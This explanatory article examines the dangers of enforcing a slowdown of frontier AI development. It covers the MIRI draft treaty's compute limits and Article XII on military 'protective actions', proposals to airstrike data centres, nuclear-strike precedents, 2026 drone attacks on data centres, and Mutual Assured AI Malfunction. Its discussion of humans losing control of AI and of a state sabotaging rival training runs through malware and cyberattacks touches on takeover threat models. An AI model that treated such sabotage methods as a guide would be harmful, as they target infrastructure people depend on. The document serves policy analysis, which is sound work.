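# Catastrophic risks created by enforcing a slowdown of AI development

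## What does enforcing an AI slowdown involve, and what dangers might it create?

A slowdown of AI development is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and governments build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. It can range from one company delaying one model by a few weeks to a worldwide ban lasting decades. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier development stops for a time. People who propose slowdowns mostly want to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI or terrorists using it to make biological weapons. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

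If a slowdown requires participants to give up something they value, it needs enforcement, meaning a way to find out who is breaking the limit and make them stop. Enforcement can itself be dangerous. Inspectors may wrongly accuse a country of breaking the rules. A government may keep surveillance powers it acquired to look for hidden computers, and a state convinced that a rival is cheating may attack the rival's data centres. A slowdown's enforcement hazard is the added chance of catastrophe from the means used to impose or police it. The size of this hazard depends a good deal on what the limit covers and who polices it.

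### Compute, chips and algorithms

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. They then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Both stages need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros), according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

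An AI system's capability depends on training methods as well as compute. Researchers keep improving these methods, so reaching a given level of capability takes fewer operations each year, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold per year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That rate is an average, and progress has been uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The estimate may also be out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Threefold is therefore better treated as a historical average, and the present rate may well be higher.

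Even at that rate, a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^23 in two years and 10^22 in a little over four. Whoever sets the limit has to keep lowering it, restrict the research that makes training more efficient, or accept that the limit will stop working. Scher and colleagues argue that if nothing interrupts the trend, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough.

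Enforcement usually focuses on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Algorithms are ideas and trained models are files, so both cross borders easily. AI chips are expensive physical objects, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An authority that knows where the chips are and how they are being used can roughly tell who could be training what.

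This works much better for training than for inference. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, controls must also cover running it, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive. This is one reason they want to stop before such a model exists.

### Three kinds of pause

How much enforcement a pause needs depends on who pauses and who, if anyone, makes them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes three cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper mostly about when it would be best to launch a superintelligent system. In the first, a leading developer uses some or all of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This requires no regulator or inspections. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the same evidence persuades the competitor to stop too. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because these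 features leave little room for most of the side effects that worry him.

A pause without enforcement has to fit within a developer's lead over its competitors, and those leads are short. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks very substantial and saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

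A government moratorium can last longer than a voluntary pause, and it binds companies that would rather not stop. It needs a law, an agency that can monitor developers, and penalties large enough to deter very rich firms. It applies only within the country's jurisdiction. Bostrom expects more bureaucracy, a greater risk that the pause outlasts its purpose, and a greater risk of a self-coup, in which people already in power use the state's position in AI to seize more power. He also thinks a moratorium would be easier to lift if officials adopted it on practical grounds than if a political movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead license systems that meet a safety standard. This might be better in theory, but the standard would have to be precise enough to apply.

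An international prohibition requires the most enforcement, because states have to check one another's compliance, deal with countries that refuse to join, and decide how to respond to violations. If it covers all frontier development, with no exception for national security and with effective verification (methods for checking that parties are keeping the agreement), it could avoid some of the militarisation that a single country's moratorium encourages. But Bostrom argues that if a global ban is tightly enforced, development would have nowhere to continue, so the ban may become permanent and the apparatus that enforces it may gradually develop into a global totalitarian system. He also warns that loose enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states and to covert programmes.

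Bostrom also describes a much lighter version. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, the two governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. Enforcement would then involve monitoring only a few known sites.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 it published an unusually detailed proposal for a full-scale slowdown, a draft international agreement of fifteen articles. Its drafters, Scher and colleagues, want to delay superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems in the meantime.

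The United States and China would lead the arrangement through an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent, and other states would join later. A technical body under the council would do the daily work of tracking chips, inspecting facilities and updating the limits. The main limits, as MIRI summarises them, are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
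| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring during the run |
| Further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

The ban would start well below the frontier. By 2025, about 30 models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the prohibited level.

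The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At half that speed, which is realistic in practice, sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the ban at 10^24. The owner of a cluster just under the chip limit could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected. Linking many small clusters would shorten the time needed to reach the ban, so the draft lists decentralised training among the areas of research to restrict.

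To apply the cluster limit, governments would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence services and police do this using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power-consumption data and whistleblowers. They reject a voluntary register because they expect each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the machines, because the technology for remotely verifying what a chip is doing is still at an early stage.

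The research limits address algorithmic progress. Signatories would ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or sharply reduces the compute needed to train it, but allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

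A party that suspects another of a violation could request a challenge inspection, in which neutral inspectors visit at short notice. The suspected state would have five days to answer an inquiry. Penalties would begin with further monitoring and sanctions, and the text acknowledges a right to use force as a last resort. A state that wants to leave would have to give twelve months' notice.

The drafters chose to let the chips continue to exist, and they openly discuss the weakness this creates. Breakout time, the time a party would need to reach dangerous capability after it starts breaking an agreement, might be short for a country that still has its data centres. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of present-day AI. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to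 act can compensate for the shorter breakout time. The agreement would then depend heavily on other states detecting a violation and responding to it quickly, and such haste is itself dangerous.

### Lost benefits, leaky limits and harm from enforcement

Critics of slowdowns often conflate three complaints. The first is that delay does harm even if everybody complies, because cures arrive later and people stay exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. The second is that the limit may not restrain AI development, so the world suffers the harms of a slowdown and gets little safety in return. The third is that enforcement itself may do harm, and this is the enforcement hazard. For example, an inspector might mistake a permitted computing job for a forbidden one, leading the accused state's rival to destroy the building. This could happen even if the limit were working, and the loss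 would have nothing to do with delayed cures. A purely voluntary pause could delay many cures without creating any enforcement hazard.

Bostrom's paper ends with fourteen ways in which a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could backfire. Bostrom sets aside the plain loss of AI's benefits, which the rest of the paper covers, and gives the fourteen without sorting them. Grouped by where the harm comes from, they look like this:

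| Where the harm comes from | Items on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| Delay itself | Recession and a more zero-sum politics; longer exposure to existing AI and to dangers unrelated to AI; a short pause that turns into a permanent ban |
| A limit that does not bind | Regulation that adds paperwork and leaves the real risks alone |
| Enforcement and its terms | A control apparatus that moves society in a totalitarian direction; an exemption for national security that shifts AI work into the military |
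| Partly a leaky limit, partly enforcement | Work going underground or to less scrupulous actors; cheating on a treaty, or conflict over accusations of cheating; a jump in capability when the pause ends |
| The politics of calling for a pause | A pause so early that people see no point in a later one; warnings that lose credit when no disaster follows; a fiercer race, once states see how much AI matters; radicalisation; an industry backlash against safety researchers |

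Only two of the fourteen dangers come entirely from enforcement, and three more come partly from it. For example, if AI work continues underground, the limit has failed, but if the hidden project is more reckless than the open one would have been, enforcement has also created a new danger. The jump in capability is the hardest to classify. It comes from an overhang, the unused potential that builds up when a pause stops some activities, such as large training runs, while chips and algorithms keep improving. The overhang results from the choices of what to police and when to stop, not directly from the policing itself.

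Distinguishing these dangers matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. More inspectors and harsher penalties make a limit more effective, but they also expand the powers that someone could abuse and create more opportunities for false accusations. Looser enforcement has the opposite effects. A shorter pause reduces the losses from delay, however it is enforced. Someone who thinks those losses are small can still oppose a particular treaty because of how it would be enforced, and someone who wants superintelligence soon may not object to inspections themselves.

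Supporters of a ban acknowledge these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several for their own draft. Delay would mean forgone AI capabilities and losses to industry, while enforcement could leak sensitive information through inspections and create new openings for authoritarian rule. But they argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence and one to ten people could control it, which would threaten liberty more than chip inspectors would. This argument is much weaker for readers who expect slow progress or trust the companies' safeguards. Bostrom acknowledges that calls for a pause can do good even when they fail, for instance by drawing money into AI safety research.

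### Where matters stood in December 2026

The prospect of a slowdown became much less hypothetical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei's proposal was milder than a pause. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators, working inside the companies with much the same access as employees, would confirm that they had. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the rate of progress and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies also signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development.

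The calls for a slowdown drew immediate objections. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to go first without waiting for the government. Amodei had conceded in the essay that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) noted that the industry had not even agreed whether to measure models' capabilities, their use of compute or how companies divide their resources. It added that the science of verification is still young, and that antitrust law might hinder companies that wanted to slow down together.

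Governments have so far settled for voluntary measures. In late September, the United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents after a summit that produced few breakthroughs, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). A few days later, six AI companies signed a accord with the White House, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

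Stronger proposals are before Congress, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In Bostrom's terms, these are domestic licensing measures, and none amounts to a moratorium.

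Advocates of slowing down disagree about whether domestic measures can be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation including limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so probably requires an international deal. If Lifland is right, the slowdowns with the lightest enforcement are also too short to get the risk that low.

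No binding international limit on AI training existed in early December 2026. The channel between Washington and Beijing does not require either government to slow AI development. Because there is no record of enforcement to study, analysts have to rely on arms control, existing chip export restrictions and modeling.

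## Could enforcing an AI ban by force start a war?

No international police force exists to enforce a limit on AI. If a country refuses to join, or joins and cheats, other countries can offer it rewards, restrict its trade or stop selling it chips. If it still doesn't comply, they must either let it continue or try to stop it by sabotage or military attack, which may provoke it to fight back. Some of the best-known supporters of a ban openly accept this risk.

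### Who accepts force, and on what terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, brought the idea of enforcing an AI ban by force to a wide audience in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a March 2023 article in TIME. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a violation. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional strikes and opposed using nuclear weapons first. But he thought the members should strike even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

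Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to make the threat of force so clear that no country miscalculates and makes them carry it out. If a country goes ahead anyway, they would accept limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

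In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, the campaign group PauseAI suggests that economic sanctions may be enough to punish countries that break a treaty, but that governments might need to intervene militarily in extreme cases. After attacks on Sam Altman and his home, the group condemned private violence as morally wrong.

Article XII of the MIRI draft agreement, on "Protective Actions", has the most detailed terms. A member state may act if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to build superintelligence in breach of the main limits. It may hack the project, seize chips or destroy data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the attacker should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under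 which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change the government. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues included these terms because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written conditions might make the power harder to abuse.

In practice the attacker is the first to judge whether it has met those conditions. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but its decisions must be unanimous, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Short-notice inspections need the same consensus, and the inspection article makes no exception for a council member under suspicion. The safeguards are therefore weakest between the two countries whose war would be the most destructive. The promise not to retaliate also doesn't bind countries that never signed the agreement.

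The legal basis is also doubtful. The drafters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* objected that no known treaty allows its members to use force against outsiders who have not attacked anyone. Yudkowsky has conceded that such an alliance would be extraordinary. The Security Council can authorise force, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto it.

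### From suspicion to war

A war over AI would probably begin with ambiguous evidence, such as satellite images and power records suggesting that a country is running an undeclared cluster. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of research on detecting hidden chips, estimates that other states could reliably find only clusters above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that deliberate concealment might raise this threshold. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, and ten times that amount in about three weeks.

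The draft agreement's dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Even if nobody stalls, inspectors will probably arrive about six days after the complaint. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before attacking, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

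Companies have already trained much larger models than the limit allows without disaster, so crossing it would not create an emergency by itself. But nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount, so the accusing state cannot tell how long it has to respond.

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a breakout time, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, of about a year. A year leaves room for inspections, sanctions and bargaining. Suppose a country needs 90 days to get from its first violation to dangerous AI, and its rivals need 60 days to notice and 10 to prepare an attack. That leaves 20 days for everything else, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. Article XII lets states skip the gentler measures when time is short. A short breakout time could therefore make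 force an early option, even though the rules describe it as a last resort.

Destroying the building where a model was trained also achieves much less once training is finished, because the owner can copy the weights to other places. A state that intends to strike therefore has to do so before then, perhaps before it has enough evidence to be sure that the project is what it seems.

In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI warns that a state may rush to build superintelligence if it believes it can finish before others stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. But if those states had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

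At this point the accusers might issue an ultimatum, demanding that the country shut down the site and admit inspectors by a certain date. A guilty government might use the time to finish its work or move its chips. An innocent one might also refuse, for fear of spying or of looking weak. A cyberattack would be a natural first move, since it need not kill anyone and the attacker could deny it. If it failed, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and bombing the site. If it bombed the site, the target could absorb the loss, hit the attacker's own data centres, or strike military bases and shipping. Retaliation would put the attacker under pressure at home to respond.

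How far such a conflict escalates depends most on whether the target has nuclear weapons. A country without them can still do a lot of damage, but it cannot destroy the attacker's cities within hours. Past governments have taken this difference seriously. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, and decided against it. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a similar attack, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

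A data centre in a nuclear-armed country may also run military systems. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military targeting system, and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on a public cloud. A government that lost such a data centre could mistake an attack meant to stop an AI training run for the start of a general war.

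The countries closest to superintelligence are the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes an earlier journal article, which argued that governments keeping a moratorium could not enforce it on a defiant government that was large and powerful enough. Yudkowsky would strike anyway and accept the danger. The alternative is to rely on pressure short of force, which may not work.

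### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Supporters of Article XII point to nuclear non-proliferation as their main precedent. These are the best-known attacks:

| Target | Attack | Immediate response | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Israeli air strike | No retaliation; Iraq was already at war with Iran | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 | Israeli air strike | No retaliation; Syria denied having a reactor | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
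| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly built by the United States and Israel | No military retaliation | Iran replaced roughly 1,000 damaged centrifuges and expanded enrichment |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Israeli strikes, joined by the United States after nine days | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base in Qatar | Ceasefire after twelve days; a longer war from February 2026 |

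None of the attacks led to a world war, and the first three did not lead to a local one either. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Syria had particular reasons not to respond. In Syria's case, Israel said nothing in public for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to pretend that nothing important had happened. Article XII would make this harder, since an attacker must publish a statement explaining what it did and why. The statement is meant to prevent abuse, but it also takes away the target's easiest way of backing down.

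The June 2025 strikes on Iran show how hard it can be to destroy a nuclear programme from the air. The Pentagon estimated that the attack had set the programme back by one to two years. When the strikes began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The agency then lost the access it needed to check what had happened to the material. The fighting killed more than a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. Yudkowsky and Soares call the American part of the fighting a limited strike and cite it as evidence that the world already accepts this kind of enforcement. By the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

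Osirak is the case historians have studied most closely, and it only partly supports the attackers. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) reconstructs the Iraqi programme from new Iraqi sources. Before the attack, Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons but had no organised programme to build them. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret and turned from reactors to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on the programme, told CNN in 2003 that it had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza's reliability is disputed, but Braut-Hegghammer also describes a larger and more secret effort. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have started a weapons programme anyway, so the attack may have delayed an Iraqi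 weapon as well as provoking the effort to build one.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined pairs of countries year by year from 1941 to 2000. It found that one country was more likely to attack the other's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, when the two had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. There were few such cases, and the data stop before the later strikes on Syria and Iran. Still, if the pattern carried over to AI, states would be quicker to bomb an enemy's suspicious data centre than a friend's, and the enemy would have good reason to see the treaty as a pretext.

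The closest precedent for using force after inspections fail is also discouraging. After Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. Scher and colleagues list this operation among their precedents. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return until 2002.

### Data centres under fire in 2026

Until 2026, no country was known to have bombed a large commercial data centre. Early on 1 March, at the start of the second Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Amazon had divided its Emirati region into three zones so that it could survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two,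 according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported disruption to local banking and said Amazon expected repairs to take a long time. Other places saw little disruption, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions.

On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran's foreign minister promised retribution for an attack on the bank. At the end of the month Iranian state media named a dozen American technology companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then announced that they had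 destroyed an Amazon cloud centre in Bahrain. They said they had warned such companies and were retaliating for assassinations, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

The closest incident to an attack on AI development was an air strike on 6 April that hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In an open letter, the university blamed the United States and Israel and said it had lost servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The centre's staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian, according to Middle East Eye's *How Iran universities became target of US-Israeli attacks*, and a student who worked there denied any military connection. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic sites, according to The New Arab's *Iran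 top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

None of these attacks enforced a limit on AI, and all took place in a war that had already begun, so they cannot show whether an isolated strike would start one. But the list of targets can grow quickly during a war. Iran declared American university campuses in the Middle East legitimate targets after accusing the United States and Israel of hitting Iranian universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks 'normalised'*. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which drove up oil prices worldwide before the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire.

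The choice of targets may have been less strategic than it appears. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and only a handful hit data centres. The analysis published by NDTV suggests that some of these may simply have been easy targets, since they were large, fragile buildings without their own air defences. RUSI thinks Iran very probably chose the data centres deliberately, but doubts that it knew whether they were being used for military purposes.

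### How data centres differ from enrichment plants

Data centres are much easier to damage. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and the United States attacked it with bombs weighing about 13 tonnes each. Most data centres stand above ground and depend on equipment that is hard to protect. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. A country expecting an attack would have good reason to put future clusters underground, though this would be expensive.

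It is less clear that the damage would last. A country that loses its enriched uranium has to make more, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Bombing a data center during a training run stops the computation there, but developers who have saved their progress elsewhere can continue on other machines. Once the run is finished, an attacker would have to find and destroy every copy of the weights to eliminate the model.

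The chips fall somewhere in between. Nobody can copy them like files, but Brookings notes that common models such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle. A government facing an ultimatum could truck many of them away before the deadline. Replacing those it lost might be very difficult, however. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but most countries cannot make advanced AI chips. If the United States, China and their allies controlled the supply, a strike on a smaller country's main cluster could set it back for years. This is the best argument for expecting force to work better against AI than it has against nuclear programmes. It does not apply to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it applies less each year to China, which is building its own supply chain.

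Data centres are also harder to judge from outside than nuclear sites. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, which makes mistaken accusations more likely. The same building may also serve hospitals and banks, and under the laws of war the military benefit of an attack has to outweigh the harm to civilians. RUSI argues that outsiders often cannot tell who is using a large commercial data centre or how much they use it. An attacker who does not know this can hardly show that its action was proportionate, which Article XII also requires.

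### Would a clear threat make force unnecessary?

Defenders of the ban expect force to be rare because the threat of it would be clear and would come from almost every major power. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who thought they were mistaken would probably not want to defy them. Yudkowsky has compared an unclear threat to the misunderstandings before the two world wars, when governments did not know what would make their opponents fight.

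MIRI adds that a country that refused to join would have little worth bombing. Members would deny it advanced chips and the machines to make them, and its existing chips would gradually wear out. If it joined, it could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes. Most countries with many chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so economic pressure would often be enough. Scher and colleagues would also require members who withdraw to surrender or disable their large clusters during the twelve months' notice. Defenders also argue that without a treaty, governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack one another's projects. MIRI presents its draft partly as a way to prevent such attacks by giving governments inspections and a procedure for disputes.

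This is a good argument about small countries, as long as the United States and China both join the coalition and stay in it. It is much weaker if one of them leaves. The departing country would already have thousands of chips and a nuclear arsenal, and it could refuse to dismantle its data centres. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and it had far less economic power than either the United States or China.

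The historical record on clear threats is hard to interpret. When a threat works, no attack follows, so the small number of strikes on nuclear programmes may partly reflect successful deterrence. But American and Israeli leaders warned Iran for years that they might use force to stop it from getting a bomb. Iran kept enriching uranium, and they attacked. Making a threat publicly also makes it embarrassing to back down, which helps if the other side believes the threat but makes war more likely if it does not.

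The reply also depends on what leaders believe about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would race towards superintelligence if they understood that it would kill everyone, including its builders. They admit that a reckless government might go ahead if it believed the odds were 95 percent for great wealth and power and 5 percent for extinction. Many governments may well think the odds are that good or better. Such a government might also suspect that the coalition wanted to keep AI's benefits for itself.

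The last part of the defence, that even a war would be a lesser evil than extinction, depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose that an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping a project and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that someone considers such a war half as bad as extinction. The attack then does as much expected harm as a 5 percent chance of extinction, so it is worth making only if the project had more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the danger of a project that was about to succeed far above that. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, but that estimate covers AI development as a whole. The risk from one suspicious data centre, which may be years from superintelligence or may be doing something else, would usually be much lower.

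## Would mutual threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace?

States might attack one another's AI projects even with no treaty to enforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments would sabotage a rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage could deter everyone from trying. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

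If MAIM worked, fear of sabotage would slow the most dangerous AI research without a treaty or an agreed limit on compute. Its critics think governments would be threatening war over events they can barely observe.

### Why a state would sabotage its rival

If only one country had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Nobody could enforce a promise not to do so. The country might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a threatened government to act before the project succeeds.

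They think such a lead would most likely come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A country that began one a few months early might pull so far ahead that others could never catch up.

A worried government would start by spying. It might then recruit an insider or plant malicious software to spoil a training run, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. The next steps would be physical attacks on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a series an escalation ladder, and each step gives the other side a chance to stop.

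Hendrycks and colleagues believe states already have these incentives, and propose ways to make the incentives less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They would also deliberately leave their projects vulnerable, because a country that fortified its data centres might seem to be preparing a bid for dominance.

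The three prefer mutual threats of sabotage to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and that states would break a treaty nobody could verify or enforce.

### What deterrence requires

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against a seven-point checklist drawn from deterrence theory. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, wrote it in his own name. Applied to MAIM, the checklist comes down to four main conditions:

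1. Each side can see how far the other's project has advanced.
2. It can tell when the project crosses a line that justifies sabotage.
3. It can disable the project for long enough to matter.
4. The other government would rather hold back than suffer the sabotage.

Critics have challenged all four. Six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most of the dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

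### Seeing the project and drawing the line

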